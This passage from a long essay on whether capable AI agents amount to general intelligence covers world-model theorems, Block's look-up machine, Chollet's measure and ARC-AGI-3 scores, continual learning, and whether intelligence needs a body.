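Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could pursue deeper goals, and the method recovered more accurate models from them. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's bound useless, but the method still worked well on average. However, the researchers had built the agents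 to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent that has one, but the claim that agents of other designs would have one rests on the theorem.

### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, that the agent sees the environment's full state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Office work violates most of these assumptions. Websites change their layout, a filter can hide rows of a spreadsheet, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The 2025 proof therefore doesn't cover office work, though agents may still need a world model to do it.

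In 2026 several researchers relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and blue would always have at least half the best agent's chance of success, yet we could learn nothing from its choices.

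Cifuentes also extended it to environments that the agent can't fully see. There, an agent might have to know the probabilities to do well even if it gets the same observation in every state. This is because the goals refer to the true hidden states and there is no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and may reach the goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the hidden world. Someone who delegates work usually cares about the true state (whether the customer has paid, not whether the screen shows a payment), but can check only what somebody observes.

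Assuming a fixed failure rate for every goal is also demanding, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead assumes good performance on average. If the agent sees everything, an observer can still recover an approximate model. This generally fails when some information is hidden. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a customer will pay on time. It makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so even a perfect record of bets doesn't reveal which it believes. An observer could find out by having the agent choose between betting on the payment and entering lotteries with different odds, but that would give the agent a richer set of tasks. Nayebi concludes that good performance guarantees only the internal structure that an agent's tasks test.

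Some tasks require an agent to have memory as well as predictions. An agent might keep the books for two firms, one that records an invoice when it sends it and one that records it when the customer pays. A late payment looks the same on the screen at both firms but calls for different entries. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a near-optimal agent isn't told which environment it is in, its memory must differ between the two at such a moment. If the agent performs well enough to choose wrongly at most 10% of the time at each firm, the probabilities of its memory states must differ by at least 0.8 between the firms, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This supports Sufficiency, because working out one's situation from experience is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

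Rare events remain a weakness under all of these extensions. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, then with $\delta = 0.1$ and a goal depth of 1,001, the error bound is about 0.0015, which is larger than the event's probability. The agent may treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Being ready for rare events, such as a forged invoice or a corrupted backup, is a large part of competence in many jobs. An agent that could carry out literally any instruction would have to deal with these too, but a high overall success rate doesn't show that an agent can.

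### Must engineers build the world model themselves?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that machines need world models to reach human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system with a separate world model that predicts the results of possible actions, so the system can compare plans before it acts. The model would learn largely by watching the world. It would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because much of the detail is unpredictable and doesn't matter. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to develop such models. In 2026 he still holds that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, even when turned into agents.

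The opposite tradition goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again after every move doesn't need to predict much. This strategy doesn't work for the either-or goals, because the agent has to click the red or the blue button before there is anything to look at. An agent reconciling invoices can mostly check its results and correct mistakes, but choosing a supplier for the year requires a prediction.

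Richens and colleagues think their theorem supports building explicit world models. If an agent can't become general without learning a model, they argue, there is less reason to avoid the difficulty of building one, and an explicit model has advantages for planning and safety. They cite LeCun's design as an example. But people who prefer to train agents directly can use the same theorem to argue that engineers needn't build a world model, because any agent that becomes good enough will learn one anyway.

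So the theorem doesn't settle the dispute. It describes what a finished agent would contain, while LeCun and his opponents disagree mainly about how to build one. A developer might need a thousand times as much data to train an agent without a separate world model, or might never succeed, and the theorem would still be true. The theorem's "world model" also differs somewhat from LeCun's. It gives the probability of every transition, whereas LeCun wants a model that leaves out most of the detail. A fair test would train agents with and without a separate world model on the same data and compare how well they handle unfamiliar tasks.

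The two approaches may also be less distinct than the dispute suggests. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that choosing an action can be treated as a prediction, so one network can learn both to act and to model the world by predicting whichever part of a recording is missing. Language models already do something like this, because their training text describes what people did and what happened as a result. Some recent systems for robots generate actions and predictions together. If LeCun is right that today's models lack good predictions of the physical world, the remedy might be different training data rather than a separate component.

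### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It could discuss poetry or politics as well as anyone, but Block thought that it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

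The same objection applies to agents. A sufficiently large table could hold an agent's whole policy by listing one action for every task and history. An agent that used this table would carry out every instruction it covered. If such an agent isn't intelligent, then doing everything people ask doesn't guarantee intelligence.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the agent may see any of 1,000 different screens after each action, and a task takes 100 steps. The number of possible sequences of screens is

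$$1000^{100} = 10^{300}$$

while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice. He was attacking the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to behave in certain ways, and a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to refute that. It refutes Sufficiency too, if Sufficiency is supposed to follow from the meaning of the words. But the people who build agents need only a weaker claim, that any machine we could actually build to carry out every instruction would be generally intelligent.

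A real agent has to respond well to far more situations than it can store, so it has to exploit regularities, such as the fact that most invoices have a due date. This is a good reason to deny that a capable agent is a look-up table, but it doesn't show that the agent is generally intelligent, because a system can exploit regularities without general intelligence. Nilsson's thousands of special-purpose machines would each do so in their own job, and somebody could connect them all to one text box.

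The world-model theorem can't rule out the table either. A table that listed good enough actions for every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the probabilities from its choices between red and blue. The table would therefore contain a world model in the theorem's sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If Block is right about the table, containing a world model in this sense isn't enough for intelligence.

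### From many instructions to any instruction

In practice, people will only ever see an agent carry out a limited number of instructions. Suppose it completes 1,000 tasks without a single failure, which is far beyond what agents achieve today on varied office work. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a record would be

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

so we could be fairly confident that it fails less often than that on tasks of the same kind. The record wouldn't tell us how it would do on tasks of a different kind, and Sufficiency depends on those.

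Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this gap never closes completely. They consider agents that choose without randomness and look only at the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it fails more often. This is roughly because small shortfalls at each sub-goal multiply.

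Lu and colleagues infer that a real agent has an accurate world model only in pieces. They show how to find the pieces by testing one transition at a time, although their method requires knowing each transition's true probability beforehand. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door where an agent had passed these tests, and it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed the tests, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck going in circles. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent that does well on deep tasks with a limited set of actions must have an accurate model of what those actions do, but need not model anything else accurately.

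No person could carry out every conceivable instruction to a fixed standard, so a test that demanded this would exclude human beings. An agent that passed such a test might have to be generally intelligent, but that claim is useless for judging a machine because no machine will ever meet the condition. A useful version of the claim has to be about an agent that carries out most of what people ask and fails about as often as a capable person.

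The theorem may support this weaker version. Although Richens and colleagues state it for all goals up to a certain depth, their proof uses only a small selection of simple ones. They suggest that an agent that mastered certain sets of simple tasks would know enough about its world to handle any task in principle. That would justify inferring that an agent that can carry out many instructions could carry out any. But the proof needs separate either-or goals for each probability in the environment, and even their toy example, with 20 states and 5 actions, has up to 2,000 probabilities. A firm, with its software, customers and suppliers, has far too many to list.

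If Nayebi is right that tasks force an agent to have only what they test, how much a good record proves depends on which tasks it covers. An agent could complete a million familiar jobs without ever having to learn a new one. "Any instruction" would include "Learn to use this program, which nobody here has seen before, and have the accounts in it by Friday". Instructions like that test how well an agent acquires skills, which the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes from the skills it already has. A test of familiar office tasks may include no such instructions.

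## Can an agent finish long tasks and still lack the ability to learn?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on the difference between having skills and acquiring them. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, summarizes the definition as how quickly a system can learn new skills.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because a developer can buy as much of it as they like, by training on more data or by building knowledge of the task into the system. His definition therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. For a single task, and leaving out a weight for how much the skill matters, it is

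$$I = \theta \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of skill the system reaches. The other quantities are shares of the information in the shortest program that would solve the task at that level.

- $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of that program that the best solution to the training examples doesn't supply. If the test only repeats the training examples, it is zero.
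- $P$ stands for priors, the share the system had before it started training.
- $E$ is experience, the information about the solution that the training offers, added up over time. If the system fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts twice.

The full measure averages this over many tasks and many possible courses of training.

Suppose two agents learn a new accounting program until each gets 90% of test cases right. For both, generalization difficulty ($GD$) is 0.4 and prior knowledge ($P$) is 0.1. The first agent learns from twenty examples, so its experience ($E$) is 0.1 and it scores 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1.8. The second needs thousands of examples because it keeps missing what they have in common, so its $E$ is 1.9 and it scores 0.9 × 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.18. The two would do equally well on a bookkeeping test, but by Chollet's measure the first is ten times as intelligent.

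Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet's substitute was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two systems can get the same score on these puzzles after training on very different amounts of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and it scored higher than many large language models that had been trained on a large part of the internet.

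A system can solve puzzles cheaply without learning efficiently, though. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of the harder ARC-AGI-2, about as well as the top three contest entries of 2025 did on the private ones, and was over 5,000 times cheaper. But Case and Danger had programmed it to notice basic patterns, and Chollet's formula counts that help under $P$.

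### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test closer to what agents do. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The agent can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it must work out what the keys do, which objects it controls and what counts as winning. A person who delegates a task to an agent at least states a goal.

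The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program, at most half as long as two separate solutions, could solve both. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent takes, compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

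$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions taken by a mid-ranked player among those who completed the level, and $a$ is the agent's number. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score has a cap, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can think for any length of time before each one.

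Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games in which at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

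In March 2026 the best model on ARC Prize's leaderboard scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with the second harness that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

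Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November. Not every model has the ability, since xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September.

### What the two scores measure

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from memory. OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and the short notes that went with them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

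According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every model, without provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. It also believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions, since the harness supplies everything needed to solve the games and lets the model decide what to write down.

A harness can inflate a score. One that researchers built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, as one would expect if the researchers had supplied the strategy. The harness behind Astra's 99.9% contains no strategies for the games and uses features OpenAI offers to any developer. Better perception does not explain the gap between Astra's two runs either, because Astra faced the same games in both, although *Transforming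 Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3.

So 99.9% seems the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn a new game. The 62.7% measures whether it can do so when it retains only what it has written in its own notes. People would do worse under that condition too, but an office agent faces roughly the same one when it starts a new session on Monday with only some files from last week. Models are getting better at working this way. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest so far.

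ARC Prize warned from the start that a full score wouldn't prove that anyone had achieved AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The action counts also leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because they measure only experience within the game and not what the model absorbed beforehand. By a common estimate, a twelve-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a few hundred thousand times as many. Defenders of the models can point out that evolution gave the child a great deal to start with. Chollet's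 formula would count that too, under $P$, but nobody knows how large it is. So Astra learns a new game from about as little play as a person does, but it is still unclear whether it is as efficient a learner overall.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 named the puzzles' colours correctly when the prompt had given only numbers. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to be unlike the public ones. This makes such training less useful, but it may still have helped.

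### The employee who improves

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. Most people use the term for slower improvement, like an employee getting better at a job over months. METR's time horizons don't measure this slower kind of learning, so an agent with a horizon of a week could be very capable and still never get better at its job with experience.

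Suppose a new bookkeeper gets 20% of monthly closings wrong at first, and each month makes a fifth fewer mistakes than the month before. An agent gets 10% wrong every month. The bookkeeper's error rate falls to 16% in the second month and about 8% in the fifth, when it first drops below the agent's. After a year it is below 2%.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wrote in June 2025 that he didn't expect AGI soon, mainly because language models can't learn on the job as people do. He had spent about a hundred hours building tools out of them for his own work, and found he couldn't teach them as he would an employee. A model might pick up his preferences by the end of a session, but it lost them when the session closed. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written instructions. No instructions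 would be enough, because learning to play takes practice and adjustment. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In December 2025 Patel predicted that developers would release early forms of continual learning during 2026, but thought that matching people might take another five to ten years. He also pointed out that companies were paying for thousands of simulated workplaces to teach models particular programs and tasks. If models were about to learn on the job, he argued, they could pick up these skills at work as people do.

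Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying fault is poor generalisation. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models are like the first. The example illustrates Chollet's distinction. Sutskever added that people wouldn't count as AGI if the term meant a mind that can already do every job. He had in mind a system like a very able fifteen-year-old who learns one job after another. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

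Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that agents would take about a decade to work properly, partly because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He said people seem to turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and models have no similar process. In January 2026 he reported that within weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. That greatly raises the estimate of how useful agents are, but it doesn't change the point about memory, because a coding agent can reread the whole project every time it starts.

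### Can notes and retraining do the same job?

One reply is that a model may not need to learn if its context can hold all the information it needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Patel in February 2026 that broad training and long contexts might be enough for most purposes. Models do learn within a context, as the games show, and a million-token window holds about 750,000 words. But an employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would fill it in under eight weeks.

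After that, the agent has to summarise. If each summary keeps 95% of what will later turn out to matter, twenty summaries in a row keep only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

of it. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for the best paper in the 2026 ARC Prize, Faisal reports, with a system that avoids this loss by keeping a complete history of what a model saw and did and letting it search that history with code. The agent still has to realise that there is something worth searching for.

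Written memory has had the most impressive results of 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, had an open-source model play the ARC-AGI-3 games without training it on the test games. The agent tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that it kept across context windows. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took this approach further with a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They reached about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, after using a stronger model to rerun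 the games that had gone badly and keeping the better score.

These systems benefited from designers who knew what sort of game was coming, but they do show that an agent can learn without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also suggest that notes work best for knowledge that can be written down briefly. The rule of a game with fixed mechanics fits into a few lines of code. When Astra played with the standard harness, it invented a shorthand that recorded a whole plan in notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". It's hard to imagine similar shorthand for how a particular client likes to hear bad news. Patel's saxophone example is about this kind of knowledge, which people gain by practice and often can't put into words.

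Frequent retraining is another substitute. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about eleven weeks after GPT-6, and Astra's score with the standard harness rose by nearly eight points between the two releases. Retraining also lets one model absorb what thousands of copies have learned in thousands of jobs, which people can't do. But a new OpenAI model won't have learned why a particular firm dropped a supplier unless somebody trained it on that firm's records, and by default OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their business customers' data. The firm's agent therefore gets better at bookkeeping in general but still depends on its notes for what it knows about the firm.

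A developer could instead update a separate copy of the weights for each customer as it works. But when a neural network learns something new, it tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem psychologists described in 1989. SIMA 2, the game-playing agent, showed a mild form of this when its exam scores fell after its training in games. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at MIT had a model write its own study material from a passage and train on it. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. As it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

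Changing a model's weights works better when the changes only need to help with the current problem. In 2024, contestants in the ARC Prize who trained their models further during the test reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, at a time when language models without such training did poorly. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, January 2026) describes a model that keeps training with reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. Its code for graphics chips ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier versions. But the method aims for one excellent solution to one problem, while an employee has to use what they learn in next month's work.

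Each of these methods covers part of what an employee does, but none of the 2026 results tests whether an agent combining them would improve as much as a person would over six months in an ordinary job.

### Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

Some researchers want AI to do more than learn what others already know. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing for such creativity by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

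The choice of theory makes success fairly easy to check. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). General relativity accounts for this extra turning without any adjustment. That same year, Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the right value, so a system that only repeated the best physics of the day would get the wrong answer.

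The exact date matters, however. Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable by 1907, and in 1911 he published his calculation of how gravity bends starlight. The training data of a system trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would therefore contain the central question and the geometry needed to answer it. Finishing the research Einstein had begun would still be extraordinary, but it wouldn't show that the system could have seen that the question was worth asking.

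A failure would be harder to interpret. The text that survives from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what current models learn from, so a system might fail because it had too little to read. Chollet could reply that needing more text is the weakness at issue, since Einstein had no more to read than anyone else. Almost every human would fail the test too, so it makes sense as a requirement only if AGI has to match what the best human minds have done, rather than what a competent employee does.

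AI systems have produced results that would once have seemed to settle the question. Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It would be odd to call such work uncreative. But mathematicians had stated both problems precisely long before, and the ARC Prize team says current AI's strength is working through open problems once someone has formalised them. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

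### An objection to the route, or unfinished work on it?

Chollet's argument is a strong objection to inferring general intelligence from a list of finished tasks. An agent could finish very long tasks because its developers had trained it on thousands of similar ones, yet learn almost nothing from doing them. But this doesn't count against building agents, because Chollet's own foundation now measures learning by having agents act, and the systems that do best are general models that developers also sell for office work.

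Whether a system that can't learn on the job meets Definition depends largely on the time span covered by "whatever a person can do at a computer." If the phrase includes holding a job for a year and getting better at it, the system doesn't meet Definition, and learning is one more ability for developers to add. If it covers only separate tasks, each begun afresh, Definition would count a system as generally intelligent even if it never improved with experience. That seems a good reason to reject the narrower version.

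The disagreement about Method is harder to resolve. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, as developers improved language models and made better use of their memory. In March, the evidence supported the view that such models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, but that view was wrong by September, so treating continual learning as a permanent barrier is risky. Sutskever has a different worry, about what agents gain from training. If practice in another thousand simulated offices makes an agent better at office work but doesn't reduce the training it needs to learn the next unfamiliar skill, then the agent route will keep requiring a lot of training for each skill, and the breakthrough will have to come from research on learning itself. Even then, the system Sutskever describes would be an agent that learns on the job.

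On present evidence, continual learning looks more like unfinished work than a refutation of this route to general intelligence, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide it. A firm could start an agent and a new employee in similar jobs on the same day. After six months, it could compare the agent with a fresh copy of the same model that had not worked there. If the agent outperformed the copy by as much as the person had improved, it would hardly matter whether the agent's improvement was in its weights or its notes.

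## Is a computer screen enough, or does general intelligence need a body?

Adept defines AGI as a machine that can do anything a person can do at a computer. This leaves out cooking, nursing, plumbing and everything else people do away from a screen. Someone might object to this for either of two reasons, which need different evidence. The first is that physical skill is part of general intelligence, so a machine that can't make a bed lacks something even if it is good at accounting. The second is that general thought grows out of bodily experience, so a machine that has never handled anything will be worse even at computer work such as accounting.

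### Moravec's paradox and the coffee test

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), gives newer examples. AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go but couldn't place its own stones, and language models can solve Olympiad mathematics problems but can't write down the answers with a pencil. Similarly, humanoid robots can do backflips, but in late 2025 many still had trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water, according to Fortune (2025).

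Moravec argued that our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent, and that evolution has made us so good at the older skills that we don't notice how hard they are. If he is right, a definition of general intelligence limited to computer work mostly covers the human abilities that are easiest to automate.

The best-known test of intelligence beyond the screen is making coffee. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that robots would "never" manage it (Gunz, 2026, *The robot coffee test*). In the test named after him, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, work out where everything is and make a cup. A robot arm at the University of Edinburgh doesn't have to find the kitchen, but it can do much of what comes after. The Engineer reports that it searches a kitchen for a mug, works out how to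 open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and measures out the coffee.

The test requires both knowing what to do and being able to do it. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* (2025), the blogger philh separated the two by acting as the body, sending photographs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and following its directions around a London flat. Claude mistook cocoa powder for instant coffee and a Thermos mug for a French press. It settled for a saucepan because it never asked to see the whole kitchen, which had a kettle. One reader counted three mistakes that a human had to correct in a task that would take a person seven minutes, and calculated a "coffee time horizon" of about 1.6 minutes.

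Other readers tried newer models in their own kitchens. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, and GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one slip. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly for another reader. Claude had been pointing to the wrong button on an espresso machine, and when the machine wouldn't start, Claude suggested reporting it as broken. These are anecdotes from different kitchens, but they show that some models can already do the reasoning this test requires.

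A person paralysed from the neck down could pass philh's version but not Wozniak's, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. This is a good reason not to treat physical skill as essential to general intelligence, and some definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. The argument is weaker if AGI means a machine that could take over most human work, because much of that work is physical.

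### Does thought grow out of bodily experience?

Rodney Brooks defended the second objection in 1991, arguing that developing perception and movement took up most of evolutionary history, so reasoning must be fairly simple once those abilities exist. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a robot with sight, hearing and hands that would build up to abstract thought from what it learned through its body.

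The argument has the same gap as the DeepMind group's argument from social life: engineers may not have to build our abilities in the order evolution produced them. Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, where an agent has to plan with incomplete information and revise its plans as it goes. Experiments in software are also cheaper, and they avoid problems of vision and movement that Etzioni considered peripheral. His "softbot", which worked in the Unix operating system, was a forerunner of today's computer-use agents.

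Results so far mostly support Etzioni. Language models have never handled an object, yet they can solve Olympiad problems at the gold-medal level, so a machine can reason abstractly without bodily experience of its own. A defender of Brooks can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies. They did, and the text may well contain much of what those people learned by handling things. If so, a machine can get the benefit of bodily experience from text, which is all that someone building agents for a computer screen needs.

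Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, never walk, but they usually develop normal language and reasoning. They do see, hear and feel, so their case shows that thought doesn't depend on moving around, but not that it could develop without any senses.

Second-hand experience could still leave gaps, but weak vision and differences in training are more likely causes of Claude's trouble with the espresso machine, because GPT-5.5 doesn't have a body either.

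### Putting the physical world behind a screen

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that a computer-use agent can also do physical tasks if someone turns those tasks into software. They wrote four programs that each show a scene on a screen and have controls for acting in it, such as keys that move a camera forward or turn it. An agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash models used these programs as it would use a spreadsheet, with up to 16 clicks or keystrokes between screenshots. Aggarwal and Welleck changed only the software between tasks, and entered four competitions at workshops of a 2026 computer vision conference.

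| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's score | Best other entry | Through the screen | Through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Reach a described place in a simulated building | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | not given | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part to touch, such as a drawer handle, in a 3D scan | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
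| MeViSv2-Text | Mark described objects throughout a video | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The navigation scores are the percentages of attempts that ended at the target, which in VLNVerse means within three metres of it. The OpenSUN3D score is an average precision that counts a marked region as correct only if its overlap with the true region is at least half of the area the two cover together. The MeViSv2 score combines how well the agent outlined the objects with how often it correctly judged whether a described object was present. The last two columns come from a separate set of tasks, which Aggarwal and Welleck used to compare the two interfaces.

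These are good results for a general agent competing against specialised systems, although winning OpenSUN3D with 25.9 out of 100 suggests that the task is still hard for all entrants. They are weaker evidence about physical work, because the agent moved through simulated or recorded scenes, and in two of the competitions it only had to mark things, not move them. A key press always moved the camera as intended, and the scene did not change while the agent thought.

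Specialised tools also did part of the work. In MeViSv2, the agent clicked on an object, and a separate model called SAM3 traced its outline and followed it through the video. In OpenSUN3D, one model drew the regions and another, trained on the same kind of scene, proposed candidates. The guide in DialNav was a language model inside the software, with access to the destination and previews of the route. As with a harness, the result is weaker evidence about the agent when the software does more of the task.

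Aggarwal and Welleck also tested robot control more directly, in a simulation where two robot arms work with a gift box. They trained two models on the same 1,000 demonstrations. One was π0.5, which Physical Intelligence designed for robots, with a special component for producing movements. The other was Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion parameters that wrote its movements as text, much as a computer-use agent writes the coordinates of a click. On 1,000 new cases, Qwen3.5 succeeded 56% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

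This is good evidence that a model doesn't need a special component to control simple robots. But it doesn't show that skill with software carries over to robots, because Qwen3.5 learned these tasks from robot demonstrations. Measuring the carry-over would require comparing a version of Qwen3.5 that had practised using a computer with one that hadn't.

Speed is also a problem. The models received one camera image a second, and Qwen3.5 took about 0.4 seconds to write an action. A glass falling from a 90-centimetre worktop hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so the model would usually see only the broken pieces. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that humanoid robots have many more motors and would need a more compact way of writing movements. They expect training to solve this, as it solved precise clicking, which computer-use agents were bad at two years earlier.

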